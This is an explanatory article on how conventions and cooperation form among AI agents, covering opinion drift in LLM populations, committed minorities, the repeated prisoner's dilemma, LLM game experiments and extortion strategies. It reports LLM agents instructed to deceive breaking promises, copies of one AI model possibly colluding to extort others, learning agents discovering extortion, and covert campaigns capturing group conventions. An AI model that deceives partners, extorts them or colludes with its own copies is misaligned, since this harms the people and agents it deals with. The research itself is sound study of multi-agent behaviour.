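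3. Solving the equation in step 1 for *h* gives *h* = artanh(*m*)/β − *m*, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Inserting the value of *m* from step 2 gives the largest leaning at which a disfavoured majority can persist:

*h*_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β.

For β = 2, this is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27, which lies between the two leanings in the table. If β is 1 or less, no disfavoured majority can persist.

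More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside this boundary for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction by starting groups with 95% support for the disfavoured opinion. The boundary correctly separated the pairs where groups kept that opinion from those where they returned to the favoured one. Gemma groups that began evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to the first, but when 90% of members began with the second, almost all groups kept it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups moved to renewable energy from every starting split.

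The S-shaped rule held under five wordings of the prompt and in groups of 20 to 500, but the wording changed β and *h* enough to move some pairs across the boundary. The percentages are therefore specific to the prompt. "Misalignment" here means only that a group holds an opinion its members would not have reached from an even split, which is harmless when the choice is between pizza and pasta.

These agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and their weights did not change. The current state of the population was enough to preserve the majority, as on a street where most agents already keep right and a newcomer follows them.

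### How large must a committed minority be?

Committed agents always use the same name, whatever their partners do. Critical mass is the share of committed agents needed to overturn an established convention. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) calculated a critical mass of just under 10% for the classical naming game with two names. Any finite population below that share still switches eventually, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of agents, whereas above it the wait grows only logarithmically. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10% to 40% when agents differ in how committed they are.

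*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) found that a minority could overturn an established convention among people once it made up about 25% of the group. The researchers divided 194 people into ten online groups, where randomly paired members earned money if they gave a pictured face the same name and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used another. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups at or above 25%, most participants adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

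A quarter of the group can overturn a convention because people remember only recent meetings and meet at random. Centola and colleagues modelled each person as choosing the name that would have worked best in about their last twelve meetings. If 25% of partners use the new name, an ordinary member has about a 1.4% chance at any moment of having met it in at least seven of those twelve. If 15% use it, the chance is only 0.07%. Each member who switches also exposes others to the new name, so a few chance runs of such meetings can start a cascade. Shorter memories lower the critical mass because a chance majority is more likely in fewer meetings. With a memory of five meetings and a minority of 25%, the chance that most remembered meetings used the new name is about 10%. Centola and colleagues do not regard 25% as a universal threshold.

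Flint Ashery and colleagues found a much wider range in language models.

| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn M, the favoured letter | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

At 67%, the committed agents are a majority. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q on their own. Some of the spread between models comes from the set-up, since the Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five and the other models had to switch within 30 rounds. But critical mass also differs between M and Q within a model, so it depends on the convention as well as on the agents.

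The critical mass of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also depends on their position in the network. Passaro and colleagues placed committed agents in networks of 10,000 agents in which a few hubs had far more connections than the rest. The median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest connections. For most of the models, a randomly placed minority also needed fewer members on a network than in a fully mixed population, so tests with full mixing can make a convention look harder to overturn than it is.

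Changing how agents meet can lower the critical mass further. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) describes a simulation in which agents met in groups and a single committed agent among 327 overturned the convention. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) models committed agents that could swap places with their neighbours and so reach new parts of the network. In many configurations they eventually won whatever their share of the population, so a figure for critical mass means little without the time allowed.

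Committed agents can also prevent agreement without getting their own convention adopted. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that making 10% of agents stubborn hardly moved the population's average opinion, but cut the share of runs reaching consensus from 100% to zero with Llama and from 91.4% to 9.9% with Mistral. This is compatible with the naming-game results, since 10% is below the critical mass for many models, but it means that a group too small to impose its own convention may still be large enough to stop the population from agreeing on another.

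### What happens when the minority leaves

De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents to a group of 50 ordinary ones and later removed them. With 35 stubborn supporters of "biological sex classification", the Gemma group switched to that opinion and kept it after the supporters were removed. With the energy pair, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only temporarily. When the researchers gradually replaced stubborn supporters of one opinion with supporters of the other, then reversed the process, the group showed hysteresis, meaning that its state depended on past as well as present conditions. With the same number of stubborn agents, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which side had been stronger before.

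The same equations predict how many stubborn agents are needed to switch a group's opinion. If 50 ordinary agents with β = 2 and *h* = 0.2 support A, the opinion they lean towards, about 20 stubborn supporters of B can switch the group to B, which keeps its majority after they leave. With *h* = 0.3, it takes about 27, and the group returns to A when they leave. The 20 stubborn agents are 29% of the enlarged group, but De Marzo and colleagues measure critical mass relative to the ordinary agents alone, which would make it 40%. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with the 25% for people.

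Reversing the capture is much easier in this example. The ordinary agents still lean towards A, so about three committed supporters of A would bring the group back. An operator who discovers that outsiders have shifted a group's convention could therefore restore it by adding a few committed agents of its own, but removing the outsiders would not restore it.

### Domination or reform?

When a committed minority overturns a convention, everyone else adapts, but this does not necessarily leave anyone worse off. Suppose delivery agents all keep right and earn 1 per passage, but would each earn 2 if they all kept left, because the loading doors are on that side. An agent that switches alone earns nothing. If a share *p* of the others keep left, going left earns 2*p* and going right earns 1 − *p*, so an agent gains by switching once *p* exceeds one third. A committed minority of just over a third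 can therefore move the whole group to the better convention.

Suppose instead that keeping left is worth 3 to the committed agents but only 0.5 to everyone else. The others switch only when 0.5*p* exceeds 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be above two thirds. This harmful change needs twice as much support as the useful reform, but it lasts for the same reason. Once it is established, keeping left is each agent's best response, even though the change is a form of domination. The convention's persistence after the minority leaves is therefore not evidence that the others are better off.

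People can use the same mechanism for reform. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* examines how pressure to conform affects when a society replaces a norm, which matters most when the norm is harmful. Centola and colleagues mention changing standards of civility online, but also the Chinese government's use of paid commentators who pose as ordinary users to steer discussion. Secrecy matters because other members of the group cannot discount a coordinated campaign if they mistake it for many independent choices. Among agents that respond to a visible majority, a campaign may not need many participants. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a minority can inflate its apparent size by posting more, and that anyone can show an agent a fabricated list of its peers' opinions.

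Some agents can also have more influence than others even when none is committed. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed equal numbers of large, medium and small models from the same family. They gave each model a meaningless label and filled its agents' memories with that label. In all seven families, the most capable model's label won most often. In two-way contests, the larger Claude model's label won 81% of runs and the larger GPT-5 model's won 67%. When three models of similar size from different families competed, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, so no model clearly led.

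De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tend to follow majorities more closely, which may seem to conflict with this result. Minegishi and colleagues suggest an explanation for both, which is that larger models more consistently repeat whatever is most common in their context. A larger model can therefore lead when its memory is full of its own label, because it keeps using that label for longer and passes it on to others, and follow when its context lists everyone else's opinions.

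The winning model's influence is harmless in this game because a meaningless label gives it no larger share of anything. The same influence over a delivery rule or a division of work could disadvantage the agents that adapt. One way to tell capture from reform is to restart the population from an even split, with no committed agents, and see whether it returns to the new convention. If it does, the minority moved the group towards a convention its members already leaned towards. But Flint and colleagues found such leanings on word pairs about race and gender, so a convention can pass this test and still be unfair to people outside the group.

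## When does meeting the same partner again make cooperation pay?

An agent that has adopted the common word in a naming game has no reason to abandon it, but an agent in the prisoner's dilemma always has a reason to stop cooperating. Withholding its warning saves it 1 whatever its partner does. The prospect of meeting again can outweigh that saving only if the partner's later warnings depend on what the agent does now.

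### How likely must another meeting be?

Suppose that after every trip, A and B have a chance δ of meeting again. Economists call δ the discount factor because the same arithmetic applies to an agent that is certain of the next meeting but values it at only a fraction δ of the present one. Both agents use grim trigger, which means each cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever.

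1. If both keep cooperating, A expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ).
2. If A defects now, it earns 3 at once and 1 in every later meeting, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ) in total.
3. Cooperation holds if 2/(1 − δ) is at least 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least one half.

When the chance of meeting again, δ, is 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 3.33 and defecting 3.67. The threshold is one half, which is surprisingly low, since it means only two meetings on average. If the benefit of a warning were 4 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to one quarter.

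The threshold for any prisoner's dilemma is (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), where *T* is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff for mutual defection. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used payoffs of 37, 30 and 17, which give a threshold of 0.35.

### The folk theorem

Meeting this condition does not guarantee cooperation. If B always defects, A's best response is to always defect too, so permanent defection remains an equilibrium no matter how long the relationship lasts.

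The folk theorem describes which other outcomes are possible. If the players could produce a pair of average payoffs by moving between the cells of the table over time, and the pair gives each player more than that player can guarantee itself alone, then some equilibrium produces that pair when δ is close enough to 1. In the warning game, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting.

Agents can therefore sustain unequal splits too. Suppose A skips its warning on every third trip while B always sends one, and any other departure triggers permanent defection. A averages 2.33 and B averages 1.33. B would prefer equal cooperation, but it still does better by keeping to this arrangement than by defecting if δ is at least about 0.83. A shared history lets agents enforce many different arrangements, and the theorem does not determine which one they will adopt.

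Whether A should cooperate depends on what it expects B to do. Suppose A thinks that B uses grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. Compared with always defecting, using grim trigger gains A (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ) against the first kind of partner and loses 1 against the second, so it is the better choice when *p* exceeds (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.8, *p* must be more than 25%. At δ = 2/3 it must be more than 50%, and the required probability rises to 100% as δ falls to the threshold of one half.

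### Tit-for-tat and its weakness

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs submitted by researchers played the repeated dilemma. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, list three traits that helped it do well against many kinds of opponent: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, and it forgives. Tit-for-tat never earns more than its partner in a match. It won by sustaining long runs of cooperation with many partners, so its success depended on which other programs entered. In a field of unconditional cooperators, a program that always defected would have beaten it.

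Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. If A accidentally defects against another tit-for-tat player, B retaliates in the next round while A, copying B's earlier move, cooperates. They keep swapping roles, so each averages 1.5 per round instead of 2. Only another mistake can end the cycle, and it may lead to mutual defection. Over a long enough run, two such agents cooperate half the time, however rare the mistakes are.

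Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random. If it forgives one in three, a single mistake causes two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. If two such agents make mistakes in 10% of moves, they cooperate about 79% of the time. But always defecting against an agent that forgives a share *q* of defections earns an average of 1 + 2*q*, which is more than mutual cooperation earns if *q* exceeds one half.

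Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action if that earned one of the two higher payoffs and otherwise switches. If both agents use it, they both defect once after an accidental defection and then return to cooperation, but an agent using it with a partner that always defects cooperates every other round. With the warning payoffs, the strategy is slightly too lenient, because an agent that deliberately defects gains 1 now and loses 1 in the next round, which may not happen.

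### Why independent learners end up defecting

A reinforcement learner has to find such strategies by trial and error. The simplest method is independent learning, which *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) describes as each agent treating all the others as part of its environment. That environment changes whenever a partner learns. The review *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that this invalidates the usual guarantees that learning will converge, although independent learners sometimes do well in practice.

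In the warning game, suppose B cooperates with probability *x* after A has cooperated and *y* after A has defected. If A sends a warning, it gives up 1 now and raises its chance of receiving one next time by *x* − *y*, which is worth 2δ(*x* − *y*). A therefore gains from cooperating only if *x* − *y* exceeds 1/(2δ), or about 0.56 when δ is 0.9.

Learners that start with random habits rarely reciprocate that strongly, so A and B both learn to defect. As each agent's two probabilities of cooperating fall towards zero, so does the gap between them, and an agent that now tries cooperating usually earns 0 instead of 1. Each agent responds sensibly to its partner's current behaviour, but together they remove the reciprocity that would have made cooperation worthwhile.

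Starting with enough reciprocity doesn't solve the problem. When B reciprocates strongly, A benefits from cooperating just as much after B defects as after B cooperates, so A becomes more likely to cooperate in both cases. Once A always cooperates after B cooperates, only its probability of cooperating after B defects can still rise. A then becomes too forgiving, and B can gain by defecting.

The outcome can depend on details of the learning process. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies a population of selfish learners who use reactive strategies and make small changes to them that raise their own payoffs. Differences in learning speed alone could determine whether the population ended in unconditional defection or in stable, nearly optimal cooperation.

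Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation, can also avoid the trap if they can see the previous round. Anwar and Georgalos summarise experiments by Kasberger, Martin and colleagues in which Q-learners with fixed partners sustained cooperation, often through win-stay, lose-shift. When cooperation was risky, the Q-learners cooperated less than people did. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) predicts where such learners will cooperate by looking for strategies that further learning would not change on average.

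Telling a learner who its partner is does not necessarily increase cooperation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), learners could choose their partners. Those that saw only one past action and the partner's identity reached mutual cooperation less than 30% of the time, significantly less often than those not shown the identity. With longer histories, showing the identity made no significant difference. A more promising approach is to train agents against a varied mix of partners, so that they learn to adapt to one another and shape each other's behaviour.

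### Early experiments with language models

Language models start the game with habits from training, and the first experiments tried to identify those habits. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and stated the number of rounds in the prompt. GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others.

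GPT-4's continued defection looks like a grudge, but it also earned it more points. The opponent never retaliated, so GPT-4 earned 10 points a round by defecting and would have earned 8 by cooperating. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the opponent would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in every round. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again, as people do.

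Fontana and colleagues ran games of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became mostly cooperative when the opponent usually cooperated, while Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless the opponent always did. No model was at once nice, forgiving and retaliatory. But a random opponent does not respond to how the model treats it, so the experiment measures generosity better than reciprocity. Defection also always earns more against such an opponent, so Llama 3 played best except against the opponent that always cooperated, which was the easiest to exploit.

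The amount of history in the prompt also affected cooperation. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds. It kept defecting when the prompt included only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt included the whole history, it gradually returned to cooperating and did so fully after round 50.

### Known and unknown endings

Grim trigger works only while there may be another round. If both agents know that round ten is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they should defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People don't follow it fully, and typically still cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

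In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) told 25 models that they would play ten rounds. The models differed widely in cooperation games.

| | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54% until round nine, so it took only the first step of backward induction. Affonso suggests that Claude cooperates for its own sake, but concedes that it may not be applying backward induction. Claude may have been playing something close to tit-for-tat and treating round ten like any other, a simpler explanation that fits Affonso's other figures. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner had cooperated and 4.5% after a partner had defected. Those rates would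 produce 57% cooperation in the last round if about six in ten partners had cooperated in the round before.

The cooperation rates are not strictly comparable, because Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed strategies, while GPT-5 Nano also played other models. Still, cooperation changed greatly between model generations, falling from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano and rising from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. An operator who upgrades a negotiating agent can't assume that the new model will treat its partners as the old one did.

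When the ending is uncertain, models should cooperate less as the chance of the game ending rises. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tournaments with progressively higher chances of ending after each round. OpenAI's model became more forgiving as the chance rose from 10% to 25%. Google's Gemini defected unconditionally at 75%, where δ is only 0.25. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studied a donation game with gossip, in which agents decide whether to give up something of their own to help another. It found that most models, especially those built for reasoning, cooperated more when δ was higher.

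Researchers can also misread cooperation if they overlook what the agents knew. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first version, which had treated cooperation rates of 89% to 95% as a departure from backward induction. The prompts did not state when the game would end, so conditional cooperation could have been an equilibrium.

### Anonymous partners

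Reciprocity also weakens when an agent cannot recognise a former partner. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) built societies of five agents in which every pair played a ten-round match and then met again anonymously in later episodes. An agent could respond to its partner during a match, but afterwards it saw only total counts of past cooperation and defection, without names.

In some societies the researchers instructed two of the five agents to keep cooperating even when others defected. The other three then cooperated more if they were reasoning models, but less if they were models trained mainly to follow instructions. A few agents that always cooperate can therefore support cooperation without anyone knowing who they are, but only if the others reciprocate.

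The reasoning models often worked out the best move for a single round and defected. Jung and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt reminding the models that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score. With this reminder, one reasoning model's cooperation rate was 80 percentage points higher with generous partners than with extortionate ones, up from 53. The reminder hints at the answer, but a general push towards cooperation would also have made the model cooperate more with extortionate partners.

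*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares fixed partners with changing ones. All five small open models differed from the human cooperation rate in both settings. The comparison between the two settings is hard to interpret because the changing partners also had no memory, so they could not reciprocate.

### Messages between players

If agents fail to cooperate because of what they expect of each other, a message might solve the problem without changing any payoff. Anwar and Georgalos tested this with 234 people, most of whom played GPT-5.2 with an 80% chance of another round. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without communication and in 84% after a single chat before play. Chatting before every round raised cooperation by less than one percentage point more than a single chat did.

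With these payoffs, cooperation was worthwhile for a person who saw at least about a 27% chance that the partner would play grim trigger instead of always defecting. Without chat, about 40% of participants seem to have always defected, even though GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation almost every time. With chat, unconditional defection practically disappeared. The equilibria were the same in every version, so this is good evidence that the obstacle to cooperation was choosing among them.

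Messages can also help language models resume cooperation after a mistake. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, paired copies of Gemma 3 and reversed 10% of their moves at random. In one game without messages, each agent retaliated as the other returned to cooperation, and by round 20 both had given up cooperating. Among agents with no special instructions, exchanging messages raised the chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 9% to 22%.

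Messages helped because these agents broke only about 1% of their promises to cooperate. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of theirs. In the two-player game, partners could stop cooperating with a deceiver, and deceivers died out when the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring types multiplied. In a four-player game with a shared resource, the other players could not exclude a deceiver without also harming one another. A single deceiver among three benevolent agents scored 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them.

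In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let four small models each send one non-binding sentence before every round. Across four games, the share of rounds in which an agent changed its action fell from 63.8% to 18.9%, and joint cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points. Not all of this reflects growing trust, because for two of the models, messages mostly stopped a habit of alternating that had little to do with the partner. Without messages, these two switched actions more than 90% of the time, even in a game where cooperating was best whatever the partner did. Often both players switched together, which two tit-for-tat players would never do.

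### Repeated play between rival teams

Some theories of human cooperation hold that repeated interaction works best when combined with competition between groups. Tonini and Galke (2025) tested this in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, with six agents per tournament. In one version, every agent played every other and tried to maximise its own score. In another, two teams of three competed, and agents played only their rivals. The combined version kept the two teams, but agents played both teammates and rivals and pursued both personal and team scores.

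| Average cooperation | Repetition only | Team competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined version, mainly with their own teammates. Cogito did not follow this pattern, and it answered questions about the game less accurately.

Rivalry may not be the cause, however. According to the prompt, a team earns 6 points if both teammates cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. An agent that cares about the team's total should therefore cooperate whatever its teammate does, so the shared goal removes the dilemma even without repetition or a rival.

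First moves seem to be better evidence, because the agents did not yet know whom they were facing. Phi-4 cooperated on 43% of first moves in the combined version and on 29% in each of the others. But two of an agent's five possible opponents in the combined version were teammates, compared with none when teams met only their rivals, so Phi-4 could have cooperated more because it was more likely to face a teammate. Separating the effect of rivalry would require another version in which the teams share a score but have no one to beat.

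## How can agents that adapt to others avoid being exploited?

An agent that learns to cooperate because its partner rewards cooperation can also learn to cooperate for less than a fair reward. Suppose two agents, A and B, exchange warnings, but A reciprocates only some of B's. If B maximizes its own reward, it may keep sending all of its warnings, and A then gets the larger share of the gains without making an explicit threat.

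### Extortion in the warning game

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can impose such an arrangement whatever the other does. In the warning game, where mutual defection pays 1, a player X using one of their extortion strategies enforces

*s*_X − 1 = χ(*s*_Y − 1).

Here *s*_X and *s*_Y are the two players' average payoffs per round, and χ is the extortion factor. At χ = 2, X's gain over the mutual defection payoff is twice Y's.

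Under one strategy that enforces χ = 2, player X cooperates by sending a warning with probability 0.8 if its partner Y sent one in the previous round, and never if Y defected.

1. Let *c* be the share of rounds in which B cooperates. Over a long game, A cooperates in 0.8*c* of them.
2. A warning adds 2 to the receiver's payoff and costs the sender 1. A's gain over mutual defection is therefore 2*c* − 0.8*c* = 1.2*c*, and B's is 1.6*c* − *c* = 0.6*c*.
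3. A's gain is twice B's for every value of *c*, and *c* is all that B controls.

If B always cooperates, it earns 1.6 and A earns 2.2. If B cooperates half the time, it earns 1.3 and A earns 1.6. If B always defects, both earn 1. A better memory would not help B, because only the number of its warnings matters. Press and Dyson proved more generally that a long memory gives no advantage over an opponent that remembers only one round.

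Press and Dyson called the wider family zero-determinant strategies, after the matrix calculation in their proof. Tit-for-tat belongs to it as the fair case, χ = 1, in which A returns every warning. Other members fix the partner's payoff. If A cooperates with probability *y* + 0.5 after B cooperates and *y* after B defects, B earns 1 + 2*y* whatever it does. They pointed out that a player could use this to reward any habit it likes in a partner that learns. For example, A could train B to give way by slowly raising *y* whenever B reversed out of the passage.

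### Why a learner gives in

The best response to a fixed extorter is to cooperate fully. Press and Dyson simulated ten learners that took small steps to raise their own payoffs against an extorter with χ = 5, and all ten ended up at full cooperation. Mutual cooperation would have given each player 3, but the extorter averaged 3.94 and the learner 1.59.

An extorter can take only so much, because its partner must still have a reason to cooperate. An agent that repays 60% of warnings enforces χ = 7 and leaves a fully cooperative partner with 1.2. At 50%, the partner gains nothing. Extortion also needs a longer relationship than fair reciprocity does. When A repays 80% of warnings, B gives up 1 to send a warning and gets back 1.6 on average if they meet again, so B benefits only if the chance of meeting again exceeds 62.5%. Against tit-for-tat, that chance need only exceed 50%.

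B can do better only if A changes. Press and Dyson distinguished players that simply adjust their strategy towards higher payoffs from players with a theory of mind, which recognise that the opponent might change its strategy in response to theirs. A player with a theory of mind is in an ultimatum game, where one side proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses it. By defecting, B lowers its own payoff by 0.6 per round and A's by 1.2, which might persuade A to offer more. But if A has fixed its strategy and no longer responds to B (Press and Dyson say it has "gone to lunch"), B's sacrifice achieves nothing, so the agent that does not adapt has the advantage.

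That advantage disappears when both agents are fixed extorters. Each reciprocates 80% of the other's cooperation, so they cooperate less with every exchange, and in the long run both earn 1.

### Extorters in a population

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, showed that extortion can't take over a large population because extorters meet one another more often as they become more common. With the warning payoffs and χ = 2, extorters can coexist with unconditional cooperators at a ratio of one to three, with both averaging 1.9. If the proportion of extorters rises further, they do worse than the cooperators. Tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and unconditional defection can each invade this mixture.

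In simulations where agents copied partners that earned more and occasionally tried something new, extorters were never the most common type, but they helped cooperation start. Among unconditional defectors, an extorter earns the same as everyone else, so extorters can spread by chance. Once defectors are rare, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy takes over. Extortion did persist in populations of about ten or fewer, where earning more than one's partner matters more than earning a high score.

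In a commentary on Press and Dyson's result, Stewart and Plotkin drew attention to generous strategies, which accept a larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation instead of demanding a larger share of the gains. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that these do as well as win-stay, lose-shift. A generous agent in the warning game might return every warning and also forgive one defection in five. It would earn 0.8 against an unconditional defector, which would earn 1.4, but two generous agents would earn 2 each.

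This reassuring result is weaker if players can identify their opponents. *The Art of War* cites work by Adami and Hintze showing that zero-determinant strategies can be effective in that case. An extorter could then cooperate with its own kind and extort everyone else, and copies of one AI model might be well placed to do this.

The other condition is that the two sides come from separate populations. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the microbes living inside them, with the microbes evolving faster. The microbes gained at first by adjusting quickly to their hosts, but over time the hosts evolved extortion and took more than 90% of the surplus. Extorters in this setting never play one another. They must not switch to defecting outright on the cooperators they have created, so adapting slowly helps them.

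### Partners that hold out

If an extorter can win by refusing to adapt, its intended victim may be able to protect itself the same way. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) reverses Press and Dyson's set-up by fixing the other player's strategy and letting the extorter adapt. The paper calls a strategy unbending if an extorter facing it always earns less by raising χ, and cannot change either player's payoff by adjusting how strongly the extorter reacts while keeping χ the same.

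The generous strategy above does not give in. The table compares A's payoffs against a partner that gives in with its payoffs against this strategy. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| Share of warnings A repays | B always cooperates | B repays everything and forgives one defection in five |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (χ = 1) | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 80% (χ = 2) | 2.2, 1.6 | 1.67, 1.33 |
| 60% (χ = 7) | 2.4, 1.2 | 1.54, 1.08 |

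Repaying less raises A's payoff in the middle column but lowers it in the last. An extorter that cares about its own payoff, not just about beating its partner, should therefore become fair.

While A keeps extorting, B gets 0.27 less per round by holding out than the 1.6 it would get by giving in. B can recover this loss only if A eventually concedes. If that takes 30 rounds, B then needs 20 rounds of fair play to make up the difference.

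Chen and Fu found some unexpected unbending strategies. One is PSO Gambler, which an optimisation algorithm had already produced by searching for high scores in the repeated dilemma. Win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only in games where a cooperator and a defector together earn less than two defectors. It is therefore not unbending in the warning game, where a cooperator and a defector earn a total of 3 and two defectors earn a total of 2.

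Some unbending strategies work only on partners that already reciprocate a little. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) considers learners that can choose any response to their partner's last move. Suppose B cooperates with probability 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.125 after the four outcomes, in the same order as before, and the learner never cooperates after B defects. If the learner already cooperates more than a third of the time after B cooperates, it gains by doing so more often. Below a third, it gains by doing so less often and drifts into constant defection. The generous strategy in the table leads the learner to cooperation from any starting point.

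Unbending players can also protect their neighbours. In *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), the long-term share of PSO Gamblers, a type of unbending player, stayed almost constant as extorters became greedier. This limited the damage extorters did to cooperation.

People also often resist extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous program. The extorters outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous programs, because people refused to cooperate fully with the extorters. Full cooperation would have earned participants the most against either program, but against an extorter it would also have made the outcome as unequal as possible. *Evolutionary instability of selfish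 learning in repeated games* reanalyses data from a similar experiment and concludes that selfish learning cannot fully explain how people adapt.

This resistance may weaken when people know it is pointless. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* concludes that knowing about the opponent and playing longer can both move human behaviour towards Press and Dyson's prediction. Some participants still withheld cooperation after they had had a long time to learn, either because they had not noticed that cooperating would earn them more or because they did not want to give in.

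### Learning to shape a learner

Extortion strategies were derived mathematically, but a reinforcement learner can also discover them if it accounts for its partner's learning. Independent learners ignore their partner's learning and usually end up defecting, whereas opponent-shaping methods reward an agent for how its actions change what its partner learns.

The best-known early method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Write *a* and *b* for the two agents' strategies and *V*_A and *V*_B for their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes *a* to raise *V*_A(*a*, *b*). A LOLA agent with one step of look-ahead changes *a* to raise

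*V*_A(*a*, *b* + α ∂*V*_B/∂*b*).

The added term is the step that B would take to improve its own payoff, and α is the size of that step.

For example, suppose B cooperates half the time and A chooses what share *p* of B's cooperative moves to repay. If A ignores B's learning, its best choice is to repay nothing, and it expects to earn 2. But B's payoff changes by 2*p* − 1 for each unit of extra cooperation, so B cooperates less when *p* is below one half. With a learning rate of α = 0.25, B's cooperation falls to 25% if A repays nothing, and A earns 1.5. If A repays 75%, B's cooperation rises to 62.5% and A earns 1.78. Repaying everything would earn A only 1.75. Anticipating one step of B's learning therefore leads A to extort B instead of always defecting.

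LOLA requires access to its partner's strategy and learning rule. It also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Later methods such as M-FOS and Shaper treat a whole series of games, with the partner learning between them, as one long game. The shaping agent learns by trial and error which behaviour brings high reward over the series, without modelling the partner's updates directly.

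In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) used this approach to explain why agents that try to shape each other sometimes cooperate. Their learning-aware agents first played independent (or "naive") learners. Even agents that began by always defecting learned to extort these partners, using strategies that closely resembled Press and Dyson's. When two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other, they shifted to cooperating.

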